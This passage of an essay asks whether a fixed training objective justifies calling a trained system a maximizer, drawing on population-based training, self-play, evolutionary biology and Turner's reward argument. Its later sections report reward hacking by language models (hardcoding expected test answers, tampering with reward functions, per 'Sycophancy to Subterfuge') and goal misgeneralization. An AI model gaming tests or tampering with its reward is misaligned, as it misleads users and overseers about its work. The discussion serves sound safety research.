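
Rotation didn't work in a simulated news service, where recommending a topic increased readers' interest in it and readers who disliked the top article tended to leave. With 20 recommenders and copying every 10 steps, PBT improved accuracy faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also shifted faster. At equal accuracy, PBT caused more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so we can't infer from the experiment how large they would be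 in a real service. Still, it shows that we can't tell which behaviour training favours from the loss alone. We also need to know whether an outer process selects among learners after they have changed their own inputs.

### When the models test each other

In self-play, the environment consists of other players. Researchers had early success with it in backgammon and later used it for Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. DeepMind's agents for a capture-the-flag version of the video game Quake III learned within a population. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) aims to explain why such populations help.

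Training against only the latest opponent can go in circles, and it can also produce a policy that beats the opponents it has met but loses badly to others. For example, human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2. A win over the latest opponent is therefore weak evidence of progress, and most remedies include earlier opponents in training.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) do this systematically. The method, as described in *A-PSRO* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), keeps a list of policies and a table of their payoffs against each other. Each round, it finds a Nash equilibrium of the table, trains a best response to that mixture, and adds the new policy to the list. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list contains only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three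 on the list, the equilibrium is an even mix, and the search ends because no response can do better than break even. Self-play against only the latest policy, scissors, would have gone back to rock.

Hu and colleagues also train strategies to increase their payoff against the strongest possible opponent. This score is much like the worst-case win rate that the equilibrium maximizes when policies learn from human preferences. They prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game, some small change will raise the score from any point except an equilibrium. The score can therefore measure progress, even though it doesn't determine which strategies beat which.

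AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, trained in a league that kept earlier agents as opponents. The league also included exploiters, which were agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. When an exploiter succeeded, the main agents had to learn to beat it without forgetting how to beat the other agents.

### Spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the number of opponents a population needs depends on a shape shared by many games people play for enjoyment. If height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at each level that beat one another in cycles, these games look like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because very few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because players of middling skill have many styles that counter each other. The shape narrows again at the highest skill levels because the best players have few weaknesses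 to exploit.

The middle can be very wide. Two Go players could use their first moves to announce which strategy each is following, then look up the winner in an agreed table, and the loser would resign. This scheme can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Each player can convey about 1,000 bits by placing stones on half the board, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. No sensible person would play this way, but training that only requires beating particular opponents doesn't rule these strategies out.

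To look for the shape in practice, Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex, Go and Quoridor on two small board sizes each, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they made about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of search programs. Some of these players tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the AlphaStar league.

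They measured width by Nash clustering. The strategies that an equilibrium uses form the top cluster. They then removed those strategies, and the ones used by an equilibrium of the rest formed the second cluster, and so on. In all nine games the clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller at both ends. The StarCraft result is harder to interpret because later agents in the league trained to beat the first ones, which never trained to defend themselves. The first agents therefore look as though they were trying to lose. Even so, the 20 AlphaStar agents that Vadori and Savani analysed also had a clear order at the top and a large cycle below.

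Logic alone explains part of the narrowing. In a game with no hidden information and no chance, some strategy never loses when it plays both sides. That strategy can't be part of a cycle, because every member of a cycle loses to another member. This argument applies to all eight board games but not to StarCraft, where players can't see the whole map. It also doesn't show how far below perfect play the narrowing begins.

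Records of human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in every year it examined, with the most cycling among players rated between about 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) found the shape in online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how the shape affects learning. They started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest player with the weakest one that could beat the current population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but almost all populations above a certain size, which depended on the game, reached the best strategies. If a population includes every strategy in a Nash cluster, any newcomer that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. Clusters near the top are small, so fewer opponents are enough there.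 A system that starts by imitating skilled people can skip the widest part of the shape.

In some games, such as Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing with skill, because a strong player must be unpredictable about where each force goes. In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling.

### What an Elo rating can represent

Engineers often measure a league's progress with Elo ratings, which work perfectly if win rates depend only on the gap in skill, in the way that Elo's formula assumes. In an artificial game that Czarnecki and colleagues built from that formula, self-play with a population of one reached the best player.

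When strategies beat one another in a cycle, ratings can keep rising even though nothing has improved. Suppose each of three strategies beats the next 75% of the time, and engineers rate each new strategy only by its matches with the one it replaces. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 75% win rate is worth about 191 points. After three replacements, the original strategy is back with a rating about 570 points higher. If all three strategies play each other equally often, they get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even contest for every pair.

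A rising rating is therefore better evidence if it comes from matches against a fixed, varied set of opponents. Such a rating can still rank two players in the wrong order, but it can't rise just because the policy has gone round a cycle.

### How many strategies can persist?

The limit on coexistence from biology also applies to these populations, though this is an extrapolation. PBT with a fixed metric has only one feedback dimension, so one lineage should take over, barring ties. Doulazmi and colleagues report that repeated copying makes PBT populations lose their diversity, although copying at random would also reduce diversity somewhat.

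Rock-paper-scissors can support three strategies, because two numbers describe the mix of opponents and a third is the average score that a player must match to keep its place. Barring coincidences, three is the limit whenever two numbers are enough to describe the mix. The disc game is such a coincidence, since two numbers are enough there too, yet forty players spaced evenly around the disc all break even against an equal mix of themselves. If each player's score were reduced by its own small fixed amount, there would be forty equations in three unknowns, and in general at most three players could persist.

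A league can hold far more strategies than this because engineers store old policies whether or not they still win, so a varied archive isn't evidence that the feedback has many dimensions. To test whether it does, engineers would have to let the stored policies compete for places and count the survivors.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now supply the mutations in an evolutionary search by rewriting programs instead of changing them at random. Some of these searches use a fixed evaluator. AlphaEvolve, for example, has found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, and a program that does this in fewer steps is better regardless of the other programs. In other searches, programs compete against each other, as in foundation-model self-play (2025), where language models write the policies for both sides of games such as pursuit and evasion.

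In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of search in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors.

With a fixed evaluator, each search evolved warriors to beat one warrior written by a person. Of the 294 human warriors used as targets, 89% lost to at least one evolved warrior. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28% of the human warriors on average. The searches mostly improved on their fixed objectives, but each objective was too narrow to produce a good general player.

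In the other version, each round evolved a new warrior to do well in a battle with all the previous winners. The opponents stay the same within a round, so expected success against them is an optimization principle for that round only. Across 96 runs, warriors from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of 317 human-written warriors that they had never trained against. The winners from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat, though not in their code. This convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

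The warriors therefore improved on a common scale that the search never measured. The environment also changes more slowly as the history grows, since the newest winner is one of two opponents in the second round but only one of ten in the tenth. This design causes some of the slowdown in behavioural change within each run, as Kumar and colleagues note, but it does not cause the convergence between runs.

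Keeping the history also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners by 77%, compared with training against only the latest winner. We should expect this if the method works. If each winner beat all the earlier ones, the latest of any three would have beaten the other two, so there could be no cycles. The drop shows that the search chose winners that are easier to rank, but other warriors in Core War may still form as many cycles as before.

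Within each round, the search also preserved variety with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts warriors into cells by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior can replace only the one in its own cell. Each cell has its own score to beat, so there can be as many feedback variables, and as many different surviving warriors, as there are cells. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in one cell, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

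## Does a fixed objective license calling the trained system a maximizer?

The rule that only systems trained on a fixed objective may be called maximizers is partly right. If self-play cycles, no function of the parameters rises every time a new version replaces the old one, so no such function can serve as the Q in "the system maximizes Q." Any quantity we named would have to depend on the opponents as well.

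The rule is too strict, though, as a claim about the training process. In the upper half of the disc game, the opponent changes at every step of self-play, yet a single ratio determines which player wins. Robust training also has an optimization principle, although the attacks differ from model to model. A fixed objective is the simplest way to get a ranking, but not the only one. The rule is even less reliable as a claim about the result of training or about what the trained system pursues.

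### Four kinds of fitness maximization

Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, writes that ecology textbooks assume that selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. The phrase "selection maximizes fitness" covers four different claims.

| | Where selection stops | Which way selection pushes |
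|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises average fitness |
| Fitness of each individual | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the available trait that maximizes its own fitness | Selection reliably moves the population towards such a state |

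An invented example shows the difference between the two rows. Suppose every animal in a population forages for x hours a day, which leaves a food density of F = 12 − x. An animal that forages for y hours gains Fy from food and loses y²/2 to predators, so its net gain is highest when y = F. A fixed number of nest sites keeps the population the same size. If every animal forages for 6 hours, F is 6, so no mutant can do better, and each animal's net gain is 36 − 18 = 18. If every animal foraged for 4 hours, F would be 8 and each would gain 32 − 8 = 24. But a mutant that foraged for 8 hours would then gain 64 − 32 = 32, so it would spread.

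Selection therefore stops where each animal does the best it can given what the others do, even though they would all do better if they all foraged less. Birch calls this best-response maximization. Average fitness is rarely at its maximum in such an equilibrium and is sometimes at its minimum.

Average fitness can fall even when no animal's fitness depends on what the others do. In 1964 Moran built a model with two genes in which selection alone lowers it. Offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes, and a gene that helped in one combination can do harm in another. Average fitness does rise in simple models with one gene, random mating and differences only in survival.

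Sickle-cell anaemia is a counterexample to the claims about individuals. One copy of the gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. Parents with one copy each can have children with none, one or two, so the population settles on a mixture in which many people lack the fittest trait. Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" treats such mixtures as temporary stops. A later mutation might give protection without the disease, and the population would keep evolving until every organism was making a best response. Birch points out that this requires an environment that stays the same for long enough and genes flexible enough, and theory alone can't guarantee either.

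### Fisher's theorem and Grafen's links

On the modern reading, Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, is exactly true but covers only the change in average fitness that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed constant. It equates the rate of that change with a variance, which can't be negative, so it appears to prove that average fitness never falls. But selection often alters genes' average effects by making some genes more common, and Birch therefore denies that the theorem isolates what selection contributes. Saying that average fitness never falls "in a constant environment" doesn't solve the problem in cases where selection can't act without changing the environment.

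The foraging animals show that a partial change can mislead, although Birch doesn't make this comparison. When everyone forages for 4 hours, an animal that switches to 8 raises its gain from 24 to 32 at the current food density. If everyone switched, F would fall to 4 and each animal's gain would fall to zero. If we held the food constant, we would record an improvement of 8 when the actual change is a loss of 24. A model's score against a frozen opponent can mislead in the same way.

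The biologist Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project starts from the individual and connects two pieces of mathematics. The first is the Price equation. In his version, the change in the average of any inherited score equals the score's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. The second is an optimization program, which is a set of available options and a quantity to maximize. Economists use such programs to describe rational choice. Here the quantity is an individual's expected fitness relative to the average.

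Two definitions join them. There is scope for selection if some possible inherited score would have a different average in the next generation. There is potential for selection if some available trait would spread once it appeared. Grafen proved four links:

1. If every individual has the best available trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all individuals fall short equally, there is potential but no scope.
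3. If individuals differ in the quantity, there is scope, and every gene's frequency changes by its covariance with that quantity.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best available trait.

The original proof assumes that there is no mutation, that everyone faces the same problem, and that nobody's fitness depends on what others do. Grafen later allowed social interactions by using inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives, but he still excluded frequency dependence. Gardner and Welch suggest treating the current mix of traits as part of the environment that everyone shares, in which case a trait can be optimal in one generation but not in the next.

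Birch accepts the mathematics but denies that it establishes any of the four maximization claims. Suppose every animal has one copy each of gene variants A and B, and only this combination gives the best trait. There is neither scope nor potential, yet random mating makes a quarter of the next generation AA and a quarter BB, so half lack the best trait. Conversely, the sickle-cell mixture is stable but has both scope and potential. The links also hold when types replace each other in a rock-paper-scissors cycle and never approach an optimum.

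Birch concludes that biologists may do better to look for conditional principles than for a universal one. Where a trait comes close to maximizing fitness, special conditions may have held while it evolved, and biologists can look for evidence of them. Engineers have an advantage because they choose the conditions. Someone who trains on a fixed loss knows in advance that a ranking of models exists. They still have to test whether training reached the top of that ranking, since gradient noise and the optimizer also affect which model it produces.

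### The best strategy in its own environment

The foraging animals have no optimization principle. Animals that forage for 7 hours can invade a population that forages for 4, by a margin of 7.5, and 4-hour foragers can invade a population of 7-hour foragers, by a margin of 1.5. But foraging for 6 hours maximizes invasion fitness in the environment that 6-hour foragers create. This relative claim holds without a fixed objective, provided that evolution has reached a steady strategy.

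This is also why optimality models often succeed. A field biologist who measures a food density of 6 calculates that 6 hours is best and finds the animals doing that. Gyllenberg and colleagues suggest reading studies of foraging or bone strength as predictions of a trait from the environment in which it occurs. Such predictions assume that the trait and environment have reached equilibrium with each other, and that the quantity in the model is a fair substitute for fitness. Energy intake, for example, may be a poor substitute if animals can raise it only by exposing themselves to many more predators.

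Suppose a permanent change in climate adds food, so that F = 18 − x. Before the animals adapt, the biologist measures a density of 12 and predicts that they will evolve to forage for 12 hours. But longer foraging uses up food, so the new steady strategy is 9 hours. A biologist who came back after the animals had adapted would measure a density of 9, calculate an optimum of 9 hours, and again find that the animals appeared to optimize perfectly. Success in settled environments is therefore weak evidence that the method can predict a response to change.

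By extrapolation, a policy that has settled after training in a changing environment may be a best response to the opponents or reward model that it helped to produce. This claim is relative to that environment, so it may stop being true when engineers replace the reward model. If training is still cycling, even the relative claim isn't justified. Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games support a somewhat stronger claim. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, so this result depends on the rules but not on the opponent.

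### Evidence that something has a goal

A best response need not be something the organism aims at. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of talking about agents in evolution, according to Wilson's review of the book. One treats an evolved organism as an agent, as when we describe a cactus's spines as its strategy against animals that eat it. The other treats natural selection as an agent. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second often confusing. He agrees that theory doesn't show that selection maximizes fitness in general, so the claim that organisms are well adapted has to rest on evidence.

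Okasha holds that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from producing working pollen. This helps the genes, which are passed on through seeds, but we can't sensibly call the loss of pollen a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that few if any organisms would pass a strict version of the test, because selfish genes are common. Human agents also tolerate a good deal of inner conflict, so he suggests that unity comes in degrees.

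An organism that passes is still only an "as if" agent. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, explains that this way of speaking helps us understand how evolution shaped behaviour but leaves open whether the organism really has the attributes of an agent.

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) also separates a trait's function from its goal. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal. Some plankton change their depth over the day, probably because this helped their ancestors avoid predators. But they respond mainly to light, so the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Experimenters can tell this goal from the function by using artificial light, because the depth that keeps the light constant is then no longer the depth that selection favoured.

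The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom Okasha discusses, proposed two signs of goal-directed behaviour. The system can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and it compensates when something pushes it off course. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl seems to do this too, so Nagel borrowed a further, rather obscure condition to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Claiming that a trained model pursues a goal requires behavioural evidence of this kind, not just knowledge of its loss function.

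### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the trained agent usually won't be trying to maximize reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. The essay is about policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan with a learned model of the world.

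After an action, REINFORCE changes the parameters by

Δθ = αG∇ln π(action | situation),

where α is the learning rate, G is the reward that followed, and the rest is the direction that makes the action more likely. Reward is just a multiplier here. It controls how strongly training reinforces what the agent did, and the agent need not represent it at all.

Turner imagines a robot that puts rubbish in a bin and a person who presses a button to reward it. The updates strengthen whatever led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later works out what the button does, that discovery alone gives it no motive to press the button, because it has never acted in order to get the button pressed.

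Turner argues that training can reinforce only what the robot tries, so it need not favour pressing the button, even though a robot that pressed it would collect more reward. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume thorough exploration, but a robot that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. A robot that already wants the rubbish put away and understands its own training would also have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would change what it wants.

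Turner considers another reply invalid, namely that selection for high reward should produce agents that want high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the only red object, selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for reaching that object and for reaching red things. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between a success metric, which guides learning, and target states, which guide action. Only the target states still matter once a model has finished training, whereas both operate at once in people because they keep learning.

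Turner allows for exceptions. If an agent happens to think about reward while earning it, training may reinforce that way of thinking. An agent that explicitly plans to maximize future reward is also a reward optimizer by design. The first exception matters more for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and reward-seeking AI before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner had not analysed that case when he wrote the essay.

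### Separating the score from what accompanies it

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated mouse trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. Goal misgeneralization means that a system stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence to pursue the wrong goal.

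The reward function was fixed, so expected return was an optimization principle for the mouse's policies. But a policy that headed for the cheese, one that headed for the corner, and one that aimed only for reward would all earn the same return in every training maze. Expected return therefore can't determine which of them training produces. That depends on something else, such as which rule is easier for the network to learn.

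If the cheese were placed elsewhere in some training mazes, it would no longer always be in the corner, but the cheese and the reward would still arrive together. If some training mazes also offered a way to get the reward without the cheese, the reward-seeking policy would have a higher expected return than the cheese-seeking one. This is a weakness in Turner's argument, because a fixed reward favours exploiting any flaw in the scoring that the model explores.

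The reward can also matter less than the data. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of earlier behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that on many standard datasets, policies did well even when trained with wrong rewards, including rewards that were zero everywhere and the true rewards with their signs reversed. We therefore can't infer the goal of such a policy from the reward function it was trained on.

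In 2025, language models often scored well without doing the intended work. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a reputation for taking shortcuts in programming. A typical shortcut is to write code that returns the exact answers the tests expect. Engineers call this reward hacking, a term that covers two behaviours. One is specification gaming, where the model satisfies the tests in an unintended way. The other is reward optimization, where the model raises the score for its own sake and might overwrite the scoring program to always report the highest possible number.

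Most of the known cases look like specification gaming, which doesn't reveal the model's goal. A model that writes out the expected answers may be aiming to pass the tests, to satisfy the user or to earn reward. Its written reasoning may not show which. A model that writes "to get a higher reward" could be using the phrase as shorthand for doing well, imitating texts about AI, or seeking reward as a means to some other end.

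A slightly earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), tested this more directly. Anthropic trained Claude models on a series of tasks that they could game, then gave them the chance to change their own reward function. The models did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that they had no strong general drive to tamper with their reward, but it doesn't rule out that they chose ordinary actions because those actions scored well. Later models trained with more reinforcement learning could also behave differently.

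### Does it matter that evolution's criteria shift?

Turner supports his case with an analogy to evolution, which selected people for inclusive fitness. People don't try to maximize it, and many use contraception. Some AI-safety researchers reply that the analogy misleads because the criteria for selection never stayed constant. Selection favoured dark moths when soot blackened English cities, and pale moths again when the air cleared. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can displace those that make neither. Bacteria with only the antidote then do better because they don't use energy making the toxin. Once the toxin has gone, those with neither do better still, which returns the population to its starting state.

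On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given moment, and the traits are the real targets. Selection favoured people who wanted sex, wanted children and cared for them, and most people still do. A trainer who always rewards the same thing should therefore get a system that keeps pursuing it. The bacteria's cycle does support part of this argument, since it rules out any quantity that selection could have been raising throughout.

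Critics answer that the favoured behaviour can change even when the criterion doesn't. In self-play at Go, a tactic may win games early in training and stop working once every opponent has learned to counter it, although the reward is always for winning. Similarly, selection favoured each colour of moth because it helped the moths survive, so survival was a more constant criterion than colour.

They also point to sperm banks. A man could have hundreds of children with little effort by donating, and he can work this out without any new evolution, yet hardly any men donate. Defenders of the argument reply that sperm banks did not exist while human motives evolved, so selection never favoured a wish to donate.

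In the maze experiment, the mouse's reward never changed and it still pursued the wrong thing, so a constant criterion is not enough to justify calling the trained system a maximizer. But the mouse kept doing what training had reinforced, as the defenders would expect. Whether we say its goal survived the change in mazes depends on whether we describe the training target as the cheese or the upper right corner, and the training mazes gave no reason to prefer either description.

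### Goals without a fixed objective, and the reverse

A chess program trained by self-play can have a clear goal even though its training environment kept changing. Its opponent changed with every update, and because some chess strategies beat one another in cycles, no single score determines which strategy beats which. The rules of chess still define a win, without ranking all the strategies that pursue one. If the finished program searches through possible continuations and plays the move that gives it the best chance of winning, it can reach checkmate from many positions and revise its plan after an unexpected reply, so it shows both of Nagel's signs. The program's neural network without the search is a less clear case, because it may have learned many separate responses to different kinds of position.

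An image classifier's loss is fixed during training and ranks every possible version of the network. The finished network converts a photograph into a label and stops. If a dirty camera lowers its accuracy, the network does nothing to restore it. Training lowered the loss, but the network doesn't choose labels in order to keep it low.

The distinction is harder to draw when a model's outputs affect its later inputs. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, for example, a recommender could raise its accuracy by making readers easier to predict. Engineers could test whether it was pursuing accuracy by changing how readers react and checking whether the recommender, without further training, found another way to keep its accuracy high.
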